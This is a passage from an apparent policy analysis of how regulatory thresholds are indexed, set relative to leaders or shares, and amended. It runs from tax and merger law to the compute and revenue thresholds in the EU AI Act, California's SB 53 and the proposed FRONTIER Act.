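Indexation reduces revenue compared with leaving thresholds fixed. In 1983 the Congressional Budget Office put the gain from repealing it at $6 billion in 1985, rising to $40 billion in 1988. In Britain, the IFS estimates that indexing the allowance again from April 2027 would eventually cost £8.4 billion a year, more than a one-point cut in the basic rate of income tax would cost. Supporters of indexation reply that this is only the value of a future tax rise the government would have to give up. A government that needs the money can still raise rates.

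A temporary freeze has lasting effects because the thresholds don't catch up when indexation resumes. The Congressional Budget Office found that postponing indexation by one year would still raise $12 billion in 1988, three years after the delay, because every bracket would still be missing one year's inflation adjustment.

Another objection is that automatic adjustment makes lawmakers less likely to ask whether a threshold is set at the right level. According to Time, Democrats in Congress at first opposed indexation because they said cutting taxes was Congress's job. A fixed threshold creates pressure for a review as it becomes outdated, but for more than a decade that pressure led to temporary fixes to the alternative minimum tax, and it has led to no change to the thresholds for taxing Social Security benefits since 1993. Lawmakers can both index a threshold and review it, as Anthropic's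 framework for AI law proposes.

A fixed threshold can help restrain inflation, because the government automatically takes more money out of the economy when pay and prices rise. The same effect discourages work. The OBR estimates that by 2030–31 the freeze could reduce labor supply by the equivalent of 215,000 people working average hours.

The choice of index can also favor the government or taxpayers. In 2017 Congress switched the tax code to a "chained" price index, which accounts for people buying less of whatever has become expensive. Many economists consider it more accurate, but it usually rises more slowly than the old index. Tax brackets therefore rise more slowly too, which increases taxes by a little more each year. The official estimate was that the change would raise about $134 billion over ten years.

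### A formula that counted inflation twice

An indexation formula can also contain a mistake. In 1972 Congress replaced separate votes on each Social Security benefit increase with automatic increases tied to prices, starting in 1975. The new formula worked correctly for people who had already retired, but it gave future retirees credit for the same inflation twice.

At that time, a new retiree's benefit was a set of percentages applied to past wages. Suppose the overall rate was 40% and a worker earned $1,000 a month, for a benefit of $400. If pay and prices then rose 10%, the worker's wage would be $1,100 and the benefit $440, which would fully cover inflation. But the 1972 law also raised the percentages by the rate of inflation, so the 40% became 44% and the benefit became $484, a 21% increase when prices had risen only 10%.

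The real formula averaged wages over many years, so the error built up more slowly than in this example. The error was also hard to see when inflation was low. If wages had kept growing about twice as fast as prices, other features of the formula would have roughly canceled it out. Instead, prices rose quickly and real wages stagnated. A new retiree with average earnings received about 34% of their final wage in 1970 and about 51% in 1980, although some of that rise came from increases Congress had voted for.

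Congress corrected the formula in December 1977. The new law adjusted past earnings and the benefit formula for wage growth, and used prices only to increase benefits after a person became eligible. It applied to people who turned 62 in 1979 or later. Slightly older people kept the more generous formula, and some of those born just after them complained for decades that neighbors with similar careers received larger benefits.

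A fixed threshold becomes outdated as prices rise, which is a familiar problem. An error in an indexation formula is harder to notice because people expect the threshold to change every year. By the time someone finds the error, people have made plans based on the incorrect threshold.

### The price surge of 2021 to 2023

Even a correct formula relies on old data. Under the 1981 law, the brackets for 1985 reflected average prices in the twelve months to September 1984. The Congressional Budget Office explained that the government needed time to print tax forms and taxpayers needed to know the amounts in advance. It warned that this lag would raise taxes in real terms when inflation sped up and lower them when inflation slowed.

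The surge in prices after the pandemic tested this prediction. The US formula now uses average prices over the twelve months ending in the August before the tax year begins. The table compares the standard deduction for married couples, which rose from $24,800 in 2020 to $29,200 in 2024, with average consumer prices.

| Year | Rise in the deduction | Rise in prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.2% | 4.7% |
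| 2022 | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| 2023 | 6.9% | 4.1% |
| 2024 | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| All four years | 17.7% | 21.2% |

Under automatic indexation, which required no new legislation, the deduction fell behind prices for two years and then recovered much of the loss over the next two. Part of the remaining gap exists because inflation was still higher in 2024 than before the surge, so a delay of more than a year in indexing left the deduction further behind. Most of the rest comes from using the chained index, which rises more slowly.

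Without the freeze, Britain's personal allowance would still have risen later than prices, with a similar delay. Inflation was 3.1% in September 2021, so the allowance would have risen to about £12,960 in April 2022, at the start of a year in which prices rose 10.0%. In April 2023 it would have risen another 10.1%, to about £14,270. Taxpayers would have been worse off for about a year, whereas under the freeze the loss continues until at least 2031.

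In income tax, these delays do limited damage. A bracket that is 5% too low adds a modest amount to a person's tax bill.

### Merger notifications and national output

The United States also indexes the deal-size threshold for reporting mergers to regulators. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and wait before completing it. The original threshold was $15 million, and Congress left it there for more than two decades. In fiscal year 2000, the agencies received 4,926 notifications.

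Congress raised the threshold to $50 million, effective February 2001, and notifications fell to 1,187 in fiscal 2002, partly because companies were making fewer deals. The same law provided for annual adjustments from 2005, which raise or lower the $50 million in proportion to the change since fiscal 2003 in gross national product (the total income of a country's residents). The threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million.

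An output index rises faster than a price index because it includes real growth as well as inflation. If Congress had indexed the threshold to consumer prices, it would have been about $87 million in 2026. An output index suits a law meant to cover deals that are large relative to the economy, while a price index suits one meant to cover deals above a fixed real value.

The pandemic exposed a limit of this formula. Output fell in 2020, so the threshold dropped from $94 million to $92 million in early 2021. Merger notifications then more than doubled, from 1,637 in fiscal 2020 to 3,520 in fiscal 2021. The slightly lower threshold explains very little of that increase, which came mainly from a surge in mergers. The formula adjusted for the size of the economy, but the agencies' workload depended on how many deals companies made.

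### Inflation adjustment for AI revenue tests

Anthropic's framework proposes a revenue threshold of $500 million, with the footnote "Adjusted for inflation", but does not specify a price index or a starting year. California's $500 million threshold is not adjusted for inflation.

Tax indexation relies on an index that everyone accepts, small yearly changes, and a quantity that nearly always moves in one direction. A revenue test adjusted for consumer prices meets all three conditions. The government publishes the index and its methods, inflation is usually a few percent a year, and average US consumer prices have fallen in only one year since 1955. The adjustment also suits a test of whether companies can afford to comply, because the cost of auditors and safety staff tends to rise with other prices.

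Indexation mainly helps companies that grow slowly. Suppose a software company has trained a model above the compute threshold and has $450 million in annual revenue. If its revenue only keeps up with inflation of 3% a year, it will pass a fixed $500 million threshold in less than four years without growing in real terms, but it will never pass one that rises with inflation.

Indexing a threshold to prices keeps inflation alone from pushing companies over it, but makes almost no difference for a company growing as fast as Anthropic has. Inflation of 3% would raise the threshold to $515 million after a year, and a company whose revenue grows 23% a month would make up the extra $15 million in about four days. Even 10% inflation would delay the company from reaching the threshold by only about two weeks.

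Delay also matters more for an AI revenue test than for a tax bracket, because the revenue test is a notch. Suppose a company has revenue of $480 million and the threshold is $500 million. Prices and the company's revenue then rise 10%, but the threshold rises only 3%, the previous year's inflation rate. The company now has revenue of $528 million against a threshold of $515 million. The next year, inflation returns to 3%. The company's revenue rises to $544 million and the threshold to about $567 million, so the company is below it again. It would have had to write a risk framework and hire auditors because the index lagged by a year. A short waiting period before the duties begin would prevent this mistake more directly than a multi-year average or a lower exit threshold.

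Anthropic's framework includes a footnote indexing its revenue test, but not its $1 billion spending condition. If that amount stays fixed while prices rise 3% a year, it will be worth about $744 million in today's money after a decade. A company exempt under the revenue test could still be covered because inflation pushed its spending over the threshold. Lawmakers adopting the framework could avoid this by indexing both amounts.

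### Why the method does not carry over to compute

None of the three conditions holds for a threshold on training compute. No government agency publishes a measure of the compute used to train frontier models or needed to reach a given capability. A regulator that adopted outside researchers' estimates would have to decide what to do whenever the researchers revised them.

Training compute also changes far too much each year for a rough formula to be safe. If lawmakers index a threshold to 3% inflation and the true rate is 2%, the threshold will be 3% too high after three years. If they assume that training compute grows fivefold a year and it grows fourfold, the threshold will be almost twice as high as they intended after the same period. Both growth rates are within Epoch AI's range of estimates. Tax formulas can avoid this problem by using measured inflation instead of a forecast.

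People also disagree about whether a compute threshold should move up or down. Before writing a formula, lawmakers have to choose between raising the threshold as training runs get larger and lowering it as training methods improve. People argue about whether to index tax brackets at all, but they agree that an indexed bracket should rise when prices do.

An ordinary price index can move a training-cost threshold in the wrong direction. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have raised its $100 million minimum training cost annually in line with the state's consumer price index, but computing gets cheaper while most other things get more expensive. If the amount of computing that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as in the research that Heim and Koessler cite, it quadruples in 4.2 years. With consumer inflation of 3%, the threshold would by then have risen to about $113 million, which would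 buy about 4.5 times as much computing as the original $100 million. Indexation, though meant to keep the threshold steady, would have made it even easier for large training runs to fall below it than if it had stayed at $100 million.

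## Thresholds set as a percentage or relative to the leading model

Lawmakers who lack a good index for AI can tie a threshold to a quantity inside the industry, such as the compute of the largest training run so far. A relative threshold changes with its reference point, so lawmakers don't have to forecast growth or amend the law. It can be a fraction of the leader's figure, such as one tenth of the compute of the largest run, or a share of a total, such as 10% of a population or 15% of a company's computing power.

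### One tenth of the largest run

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from April 2025, sketches how a threshold set relative to the leading model might work. At the start of each quarter, a regulator would note the largest training run to date. For the next three months, the rule would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of that compute.

Relative thresholds are attractive mainly because they keep the number of models regulators must oversee steady. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, developers spent roughly 90% of each year's training compute on models within a factor of ten of that year's largest. A typical model in this group uses about 32% as much compute as the largest (the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale). Suppose the threshold covers this group and the largest run takes 20% of the year's total. A typical covered model then takes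 about 6.3%, so 90% of the total is enough for 14 of them. Because the calculation uses only shares of the total, the count would still be 14 if the industry used a hundred times as much compute.

The number of covered models does change with the largest run's share of total training compute. If that run takes 50%, the same arithmetic gives about 6 covered models, and if it takes 5%, about 57. Past years roughly fit this pattern. GPT-3 took 46% of the recorded training compute in 2020, which implies about 6 models, and the database has 7. In 2022 the largest model took 15%, which implies 19, and the database has 16.

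### The forecast to 2028

To forecast the counts, Kumar and Manning projected the total compute used for AI. They assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth in their historical data and the 3.4-fold growth forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varied assumptions. The table gives the median, with the 90% range in brackets.

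| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals and the last counts only new models, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. Going by the medians, about 48 new models would pass 10^25 during 2028 and 34 would pass 10^26, compared with 15 under the relative threshold. The absolute thresholds would still give a regulator two to three times as much new work, and the gap widens every year.

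The count can also vary even if the median is steady. The range for 2028 is 7 to 35, and the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11.

The forecasts for fixed thresholds are probably too low because the database includes only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or widely used. The forecasts also leave out versions that other companies modify, but they include Chinese models that may never be sold in Europe or the United States. Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count was within the 90% range. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from those same years, though they call the result considerable evidence.

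### The forecast and events since

The first forecast was for the end of 2025. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI's list already had 33 models above 10^25, just inside the forecast range. This barely tests the method, because there were already about 30 when Kumar and Manning wrote. The same list had only two models above 10^26, one of them doubtful, so reaching the median forecast of seven by December would have taken five or six more in about six months.

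Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 is close to Epoch AI's projection of about 30. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement adds little confidence. Kumar and Manning also expected two models above 10^27 by then, with a range of zero to five. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in July was about half that threshold. The count may still fall within the range, but the largest runs have grown more slowly than in the median case.

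This slowdown would have kept a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run near 5×10^25 FLOP from early 2025 to mid-2026. The threshold would have behaved like a fixed one, covering more new models as other developers caught up. In 2024, for example, the largest model released, GPT-4o, was smaller than the previous year's largest, and Kumar and Manning's median estimate of the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 31, about twice the later level.

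### When the leader jumps

If a threshold is set relative to the largest training run, coverage grows gradually when the leader stalls and other developers catch up, but it can shrink overnight when the leader's compute jumps. Suppose the threshold is one tenth of the largest run, and that run goes from 10^27 operations to 3×10^28. The threshold rises from 10^26 to 3×10^27, so a model trained with 5×10^26 operations is no longer covered, though nothing about it has changed. The former leader is no longer covered either, because 10^27 operations is now only a thirtieth of the largest run. Whenever the leader's compute rises more than tenfold at once, the new leader is the only one this rule covers.

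A threshold set at 10% of the largest training run would have risen about ninefold in February 2025. Until then the largest run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at about 5×10^25 operations, so the threshold would have been 5×10^24. Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, would have raised it to 4.6×10^25. GPT-4o, then nine months old, had used an estimated 3.8×10^25 operations, so it would have fallen below the new threshold, along with nearly every other model of its generation.

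A law could let each model keep the status it had when its developer trained it, which is the natural reading of Kumar and Manning's quarterly version. GPT-4o would then have stayed under the rule, but a rival could have trained an equally capable model the next quarter and faced no duties. That difference would be hard to defend if the law aims at a particular danger. Keeping the original status makes more sense if lawmakers mainly fear the unknown abilities of the newest models.

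Lawmakers could also set the threshold relative to the third-largest developer instead of the largest. Suppose three companies' largest runs are 10^27, 8×10^26 and 6×10^26 operations, and the threshold is a tenth of the third, or 6×10^25. If the first company jumps to 3×10^28, the threshold stays the same until the third-largest run grows. But the regulator would need reliable figures from three companies.

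### A reference point that companies keep secret

Unlike a fixed threshold, a relative one requires a developer to know the leading model's training compute as well as its own, and most leading developers don't publish that figure. Estimates of the largest run in 2026 range from Epoch AI's 5×10^26 to the 10^27 in press reports. A threshold set at 10% of the largest run could therefore be 5×10^25 or 10^26, and a developer planning a run of 7×10^25 could not tell whether it would exceed the threshold.

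A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish only the threshold, but if the threshold is 10% of the leader's figure, anyone could multiply it by ten to recover that figure. Rounding the threshold to the nearest power of ten would hide the figure better, but the threshold would then move in tenfold jumps.

Quarterly updates also reduce the advance notice that makes compute thresholds useful. A training run that lasts three months or more can start under one threshold and finish under another. Applying the threshold in force on the day training starts would solve this, but it would cover a few models under outdated figures.

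A threshold can measure distance from the leading model in time instead of compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 for slowing AI development, would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. An auditor needs only the date training finished to apply this threshold. If a company's newest model were much more capable than its last, the company would have to wait nine months to use it for AI research, which would give outsiders time to study it. It is hard to check that nobody inside the company uses the newer model early.

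### The strongest open-weight model

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 controlled exports of the weights of closed models, which developers keep private, if training took 10^26 operations or more. But it exempted any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, which anyone can download (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework*, 2025).

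The logic is sound, since restricting a closed model achieves little when foreign buyers can download a better one for free. It also partly avoids the secrecy problem, because anyone can test an open-weight model. However, testers would need private access to the closed model, and the announcement did not explain how officials would compare the two.

A reference point of this kind can rise in a day, and it can never fall, because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. If the rule had been in force in November 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, that release would have freed every closed model weaker than Kimi from the American export controls. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect, so no such case arose under the exemption.

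### A share of the original model

Some rules compare the compute used to modify a model with the compute used to train the original. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI treat a company that modifies another developer's model as a provider, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did. The Diffusion rule had a similar test for approved data-center operators. They needed permission to train a controlled model outside a list of allied countries, but they could fine-tune one there if this took no more than 25% of the original number of training operations, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

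A percentage is a suitable test of whether a company that modifies a model becomes a provider, because it roughly measures how much of the final model is the company's own work. The threshold also scales with the compute used to train the original. Suppose a company spends 1.2×10^25 operations modifying a model that took 3×10^25 to train. That is 40% of the original compute, so the company becomes a provider. If the original's developer releases a successor trained with 3×10^26 operations and the company does the same work on it, the share falls to 4% and the company counts only as a user of someone else's model.

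The one-third rule therefore allows larger modifications as models grow. A company could use 1.6×10^26 operations to modify a model the size of Grok 4 without becoming a provider, although a new model trained with that much compute would be at 16 times the EU threshold. A series of modifications may also stay below the one-third threshold. If one company adds 30% to a model's training compute and another adds 30% more, neither exceeds a third when each counts only the compute it added.

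Fine-tuning usually used far less than a third as much compute as pre-training in 2024, but even a little fine-tuning can change a model's risks, for example by restoring hacking skills that the developer had removed.

Secrecy also affects modifiers, who may not know the original model's compute. If they cannot find out or estimate the figure, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the Commission's guidelines replace the relative threshold with a fixed one of about 3.3×10^24, a third of the Act's own threshold of 10^25.

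### Ten percent of the population

The EU's Digital Services Act sets a threshold as a share of the EU population, a figure that is public and changes slowly. The Act's heaviest duties apply to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The Commission adjusts the user number back to 10% only when the population has changed by at least 5% since 2020 or since the last adjustment, and it rounds the new number to whole millions.

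In a population of roughly 450 million, a 5% rise would add more than 22 million people and move the threshold to 47 million. Platforms near the threshold don't have to follow every new census estimate. The threshold does jump slightly when the adjustment comes, but a change from 45 to 47 million would affect few companies.

The same 5% margin would make almost no difference for compute, because a quantity that grows fivefold a year passes it in about 11 days. A regulator that wanted to move a compute threshold less often could wait until the largest run had doubled, which takes about five months at that rate. Small corrections to the estimates would then not move the threshold, but a thirtyfold jump still would.

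### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research, meaning work that makes AI models more capable. Companies have much more control over their total compute than platforms have over the population of Europe, which no platform can meaningfully change. The paper's example company uses 66% of its compute for capability research, with 64% going to the research itself and 2% to serving customers in ways that feed back into training. After the change, this share falls to 20%, and the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

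To apply the limit, a company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chips to a common unit and sort the jobs into categories. It might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean (2026), in a blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

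Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if only large training runs were limited, researchers would keep finding better methods while those runs waited. Companies could then apply all these improvements at once when the runs resumed, producing a sudden burst of progress. A limit on research would reduce this backlog by slowing the discovery of new methods.

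In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean (usernames elifland and romeo) compare a cap on AI R&D compute with a deployment lag, which keeps the newest models out of research. They slightly prefer the cap but would ideally use both, because the cap slows progress immediately and the lag has more effect in the long run.

The calculation depends on what counts as capability research, since the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen would count such mixed work toward the limit. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They note that a regulator could avoid having to draw this line by counting everything a company does, but this would leave no room for safety research.

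Auditing errors matter more when the limit is low. Dean and Larsen argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, then under a 15% limit, a company that reported using 15% for research might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the law allowed.

### The denominator problem

A company can lower its research share without doing less research. Suppose it uses 66 of its 100 units of compute for capability research. If it adds 100 units and uses them all to serve customers, the research share falls from 66% to 33%. To reach 15%, it would need 440 units in total.

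More than quadrupling a company's compute is realistic at the rate the leading companies are growing. Anthropic's spending on compute has been increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Suppose a company immediately meets a 15% limit by cutting research from 66 units of compute to 15, out of a total of 100. If its total compute then quadruples every year, the limit will allow 66 units of research again after about 13 months, or after about 16 months with threefold growth.

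Without the limit, the company would have been spending about 290 units on research after those 13 months. In this example, a constant percentage delays the growth of research by about a year, close to Larsen and Dean's estimate, but does not stop it.

The Diffusion rule also used percentages to limit where companies could put their chips. Some approved companies could install no more than 7% of their controlled computing power in any single country outside the United States and its listed allies. A company with the equivalent of a million chips could have put 70,000 in one such country. If it grew to four million, the limit would have risen to 280,000.

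A merger can change a share even faster than growth can. If a laboratory that uses 66 of its 100 units of compute for research becomes part of a cloud company with another 900 units, the share falls from 66% to 6.6%. A law would have to specify whose chips belong in the total. It would also have to address idle chips. Dean and Larsen's example includes them in the total, which could let a company lower its share by buying extra chips and leaving them off.

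Lawmakers could prevent all this by using a fixed base. If the limit were 15% of a company's January 2027 compute, the example company could spend 15 units on research however large it became. But that is a fixed threshold written as a percentage, and it would need revision like any other. It would also favor companies that happened to be large on the chosen date.

Growth makes a minimum share more demanding in absolute terms, whereas it loosens a maximum share. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities research. If a company doubles its compute from 100 units to 200, its required safety research rises from 25 units to 50, and its allowance for capabilities research rises from 5 to 10.

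AI Futures Project proposes that the government adjust these percentages as it measures what the models can do. The group criticizes a constant percentage because most of the extra time it provides comes early, while AI is still relatively weak. It would rather have more time later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

An economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests that setting the shares in advance may do less harm than this criticism implies. The model simulates a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the constant-share rules Gan tested, committing before anyone knew how well safety research would work did little harm, unless that research also made AI more capable. In another test, an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe fell to 51% when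 the laboratory took compute from customers for safety research and concentrated that research early. The best rule that also cut capability research did less than one percentage point better. These results depend on the numbers Gan chose for the model, but they suggest that a limit on capability research may add little if a company already has to do enough safety research early on.

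## Who may change an AI threshold, and by what procedure

Under both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, someone has to decide to change an outdated threshold, because neither law adjusts its thresholds by formula. The laws differ on who decides, which way the threshold can move and how long the change takes.

| Law or proposal | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Scheduled review | Wait before a change takes effect |
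|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | None | Normally three to six months |
| California's SB 53 | Legislature, with advice from a state department | Up or down | Every year | Depends on the new statute |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | At least every two years | At least 180 days |

### The European Commission's power

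The Commission can amend the threshold under Article 51(3) of the AI Act by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that needs no vote of approval. Under the wording reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission "shall adopt" such acts "when necessary" for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art", which is closer to an instruction than a permission. But the article sets no date for a review, so the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

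The Commission can use the same power to add benchmarks and indicators as well as change the number, so it could adopt a scoring formula like the one from Hobbhahn and colleagues without a new law.

According to the European Commission's *Article 97*, the Commission must consult experts from every member state before adopting an act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period to six. An objection from either blocks the act. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, but changes already in force would stand.

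If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it grows by half in three months and more than doubles in six. A delay of three or six months is tolerable for a threshold that moves by a factor of ten. Most of the delay so far has occurred before the procedure started.

Companies and governments were asking for an updated threshold by mid-2025. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, urged the Commission to quickly raise the threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 risked covering less capable models than lawmakers had intended. That July, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in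 September.

In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold.

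The rules became enforceable on August 2, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The original threshold was still in place then, and the Commission's website still gave it as 10^25 in late November. Lawmakers had amended other parts of the Act that summer through the Digital Omnibus package, but they did not change Article 51. If the Commission adopted an act in December 2026, it would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

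On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2026, a single delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would free about 50 models from the presumption of systemic risk, though some of them may never reach the European market. The burden on French and German companies is a weak argument for raising it, because that burden has little bearing on whether those models are safe. A better argument is that the threshold no longer meets the Act's own test of reflecting the state of the art, since 10^25 operations is only about a fiftieth of the largest known run.

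### Decisions about single models

The Commission can also exempt individual models that pass the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must make this case when it notifies the Commission and base it on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission finds the evidence too weak, the heavier duties still apply.

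Because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, this argument becomes easier to make as those models advance. A model trained with 1.2×10^25 operations used about a fortieth of the compute of the largest known run, so its provider could plausibly show that the model is far behind. If the Commission readily accepted such arguments, the fixed threshold would work much like a relative one. But the word "exceptionally" suggests that rebuttals should be rare, and judging 50 of them would take far more work than changing the threshold once.

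Conversely, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is equivalent to those above it. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

This power lets the Commission deal with a small but dangerous model without changing the rules for other small models. The Commission still has to find out that the model is dangerous, and a model below the threshold attracts less attention. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act grant no similar power.

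### California, New York and Illinois

In California, only the legislature can change the thresholds. The state's Department of Technology must advise it by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists five things the department must consider:

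- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, with a preference for matching a federal definition if it suits the law's purposes
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

Advance notice, simplicity and outside verification favor training compute over a capability test. None of the five considerations is how dangerous a model is. The statute also directs the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A small model trained with little compute is not at the frontier, even if it matches the dangerous abilities of last year's leading models, so the department would find it harder to justify a lower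 threshold than a higher one.

Earlier California bills gave agencies more power. Under the final version of the vetoed SB 1047, a state agency would have set the compute thresholds from 2027, and 10^26 would have stayed in force until it did. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that power among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The department's yearly advice replaced the Attorney General's power.

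New California statutes usually take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass. If the department recommends a change in its first report and the legislature agrees, the new threshold will probably apply from January 2028. By then, the largest training run could be five times as large. The legislature can act faster with an urgency bill, but that needs a two-thirds vote.

New York and Illinois use California's definition of a frontier model, but a change in California would not by itself change the law in either state. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations, a model trained with 3×10^26 would still be a frontier model in New York and Illinois but not in California. States do change their definitions, as New York's legislature did in March 2026. California's department must consider federal and international thresholds but need not consider those of other states.

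The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports the three states' emphasis on transparency because the technology changes "faster than prescriptive rules can track". Light duties limit the burden that an outdated threshold places on companies, but they do nothing about dangerous models that the threshold misses.

### The FRONTIER Act's upward-only power

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Under section 3(f) of the July 2026 U.S. House text, this official could raise the compute threshold and the revenue and spending amounts by regulation, but could not lower them.

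The criteria for using this power could justify lowering a threshold, but the Under Secretary can only raise it or leave it unchanged. The Under Secretary must choose the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to exclude those that do not. A threshold can fail that test by being too high or too low. The Under Secretary must also take account of inflation, development costs, the effect on companies, and advances in hardware and algorithms. Better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold.

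The Under Secretary must decide at least every two years whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. Anthropic's framework proposes doing this twice as often. An Under Secretary who thought the threshold was already too high could say so in the published reasons, which would at least alert Congress.

An increase could not take effect until at least 180 days after the final regulation, and it would apply only to duties that arise from then on. Companies need time to prepare for new duties, but the Under Secretary could only raise a threshold, which removes duties. Federal law normally requires a 30-day wait before a new regulation takes effect, but exempts regulations that relieve a restriction. Under the bill, a company would have to keep following rules for six months after the Under Secretary had decided it should be exempt. However, the delay would give critics time to challenge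 the increase before any company's duties end.

The Under Secretary could change the threshold amounts but not what counts toward them. The bill counts the compute used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications. It does not mention the compute used to produce synthetic training data, and section 3(f) would not let the Under Secretary add it.

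The section also mistakenly refers to the thresholds in subsections (l), (o) and (v) of section 2, which has numbered paragraphs rather than lettered subsections. The right definitions are in paragraphs 12, 15 and 22, which match the letters' positions in the alphabet. A court would probably read the letters as numbers, but Congress should correct the mistake before passing the bill.

### When dangerous capability becomes cheaper

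Suppose a new training method makes it possible to build, with only 2×10^25 operations, a model that gives an amateur real help with a biological weapon. This would not be a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act, so even a large frontier developer would not have to cover it in its risk framework. The Under Secretary could publish a warning and refuse to raise the threshold, but bringing the model under the Act would take a new statute.

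An increase might also be hard to undo. Suppose the Under Secretary raises the threshold to 10^27 and then learns that models trained with 3×10^26 operations are dangerous. Going back to 10^26 would mean lowering the threshold. The Under Secretary could argue that repealing the earlier regulation is allowed, because federal law treats repeal as part of rulemaking, but a company about to lose its exemption would have good grounds to sue. A cautious official might avoid this risk by never raising the threshold, but the Act would then cover more and more harmless models.

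The drafters could still have good reasons for the limit. A startup that trains models below 10^26 operations can promise its investors that no agency will extend the Act to those models. The limit also suits the most predictable problem with a fixed threshold, which is that it covers more models every year. Some members of Congress might support rules for a handful of companies only if a later administration could not extend them to hundreds more.

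These reasons are strongest if Congress can act quickly when dangerous models become cheaper to build. The slow progress of AI bills in the summer of 2026 suggests it might not be able to.

Congress could instead let the Under Secretary move the threshold in either direction within a fixed range, such as 10^25 to 10^28. Startups below 10^25 would keep their certainty, and the Under Secretary could reverse a mistaken increase. Companies between 10^25 and 10^26 would lose some certainty, but a long notice period for reductions would give them time to prepare.

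### Legal limits on US agencies

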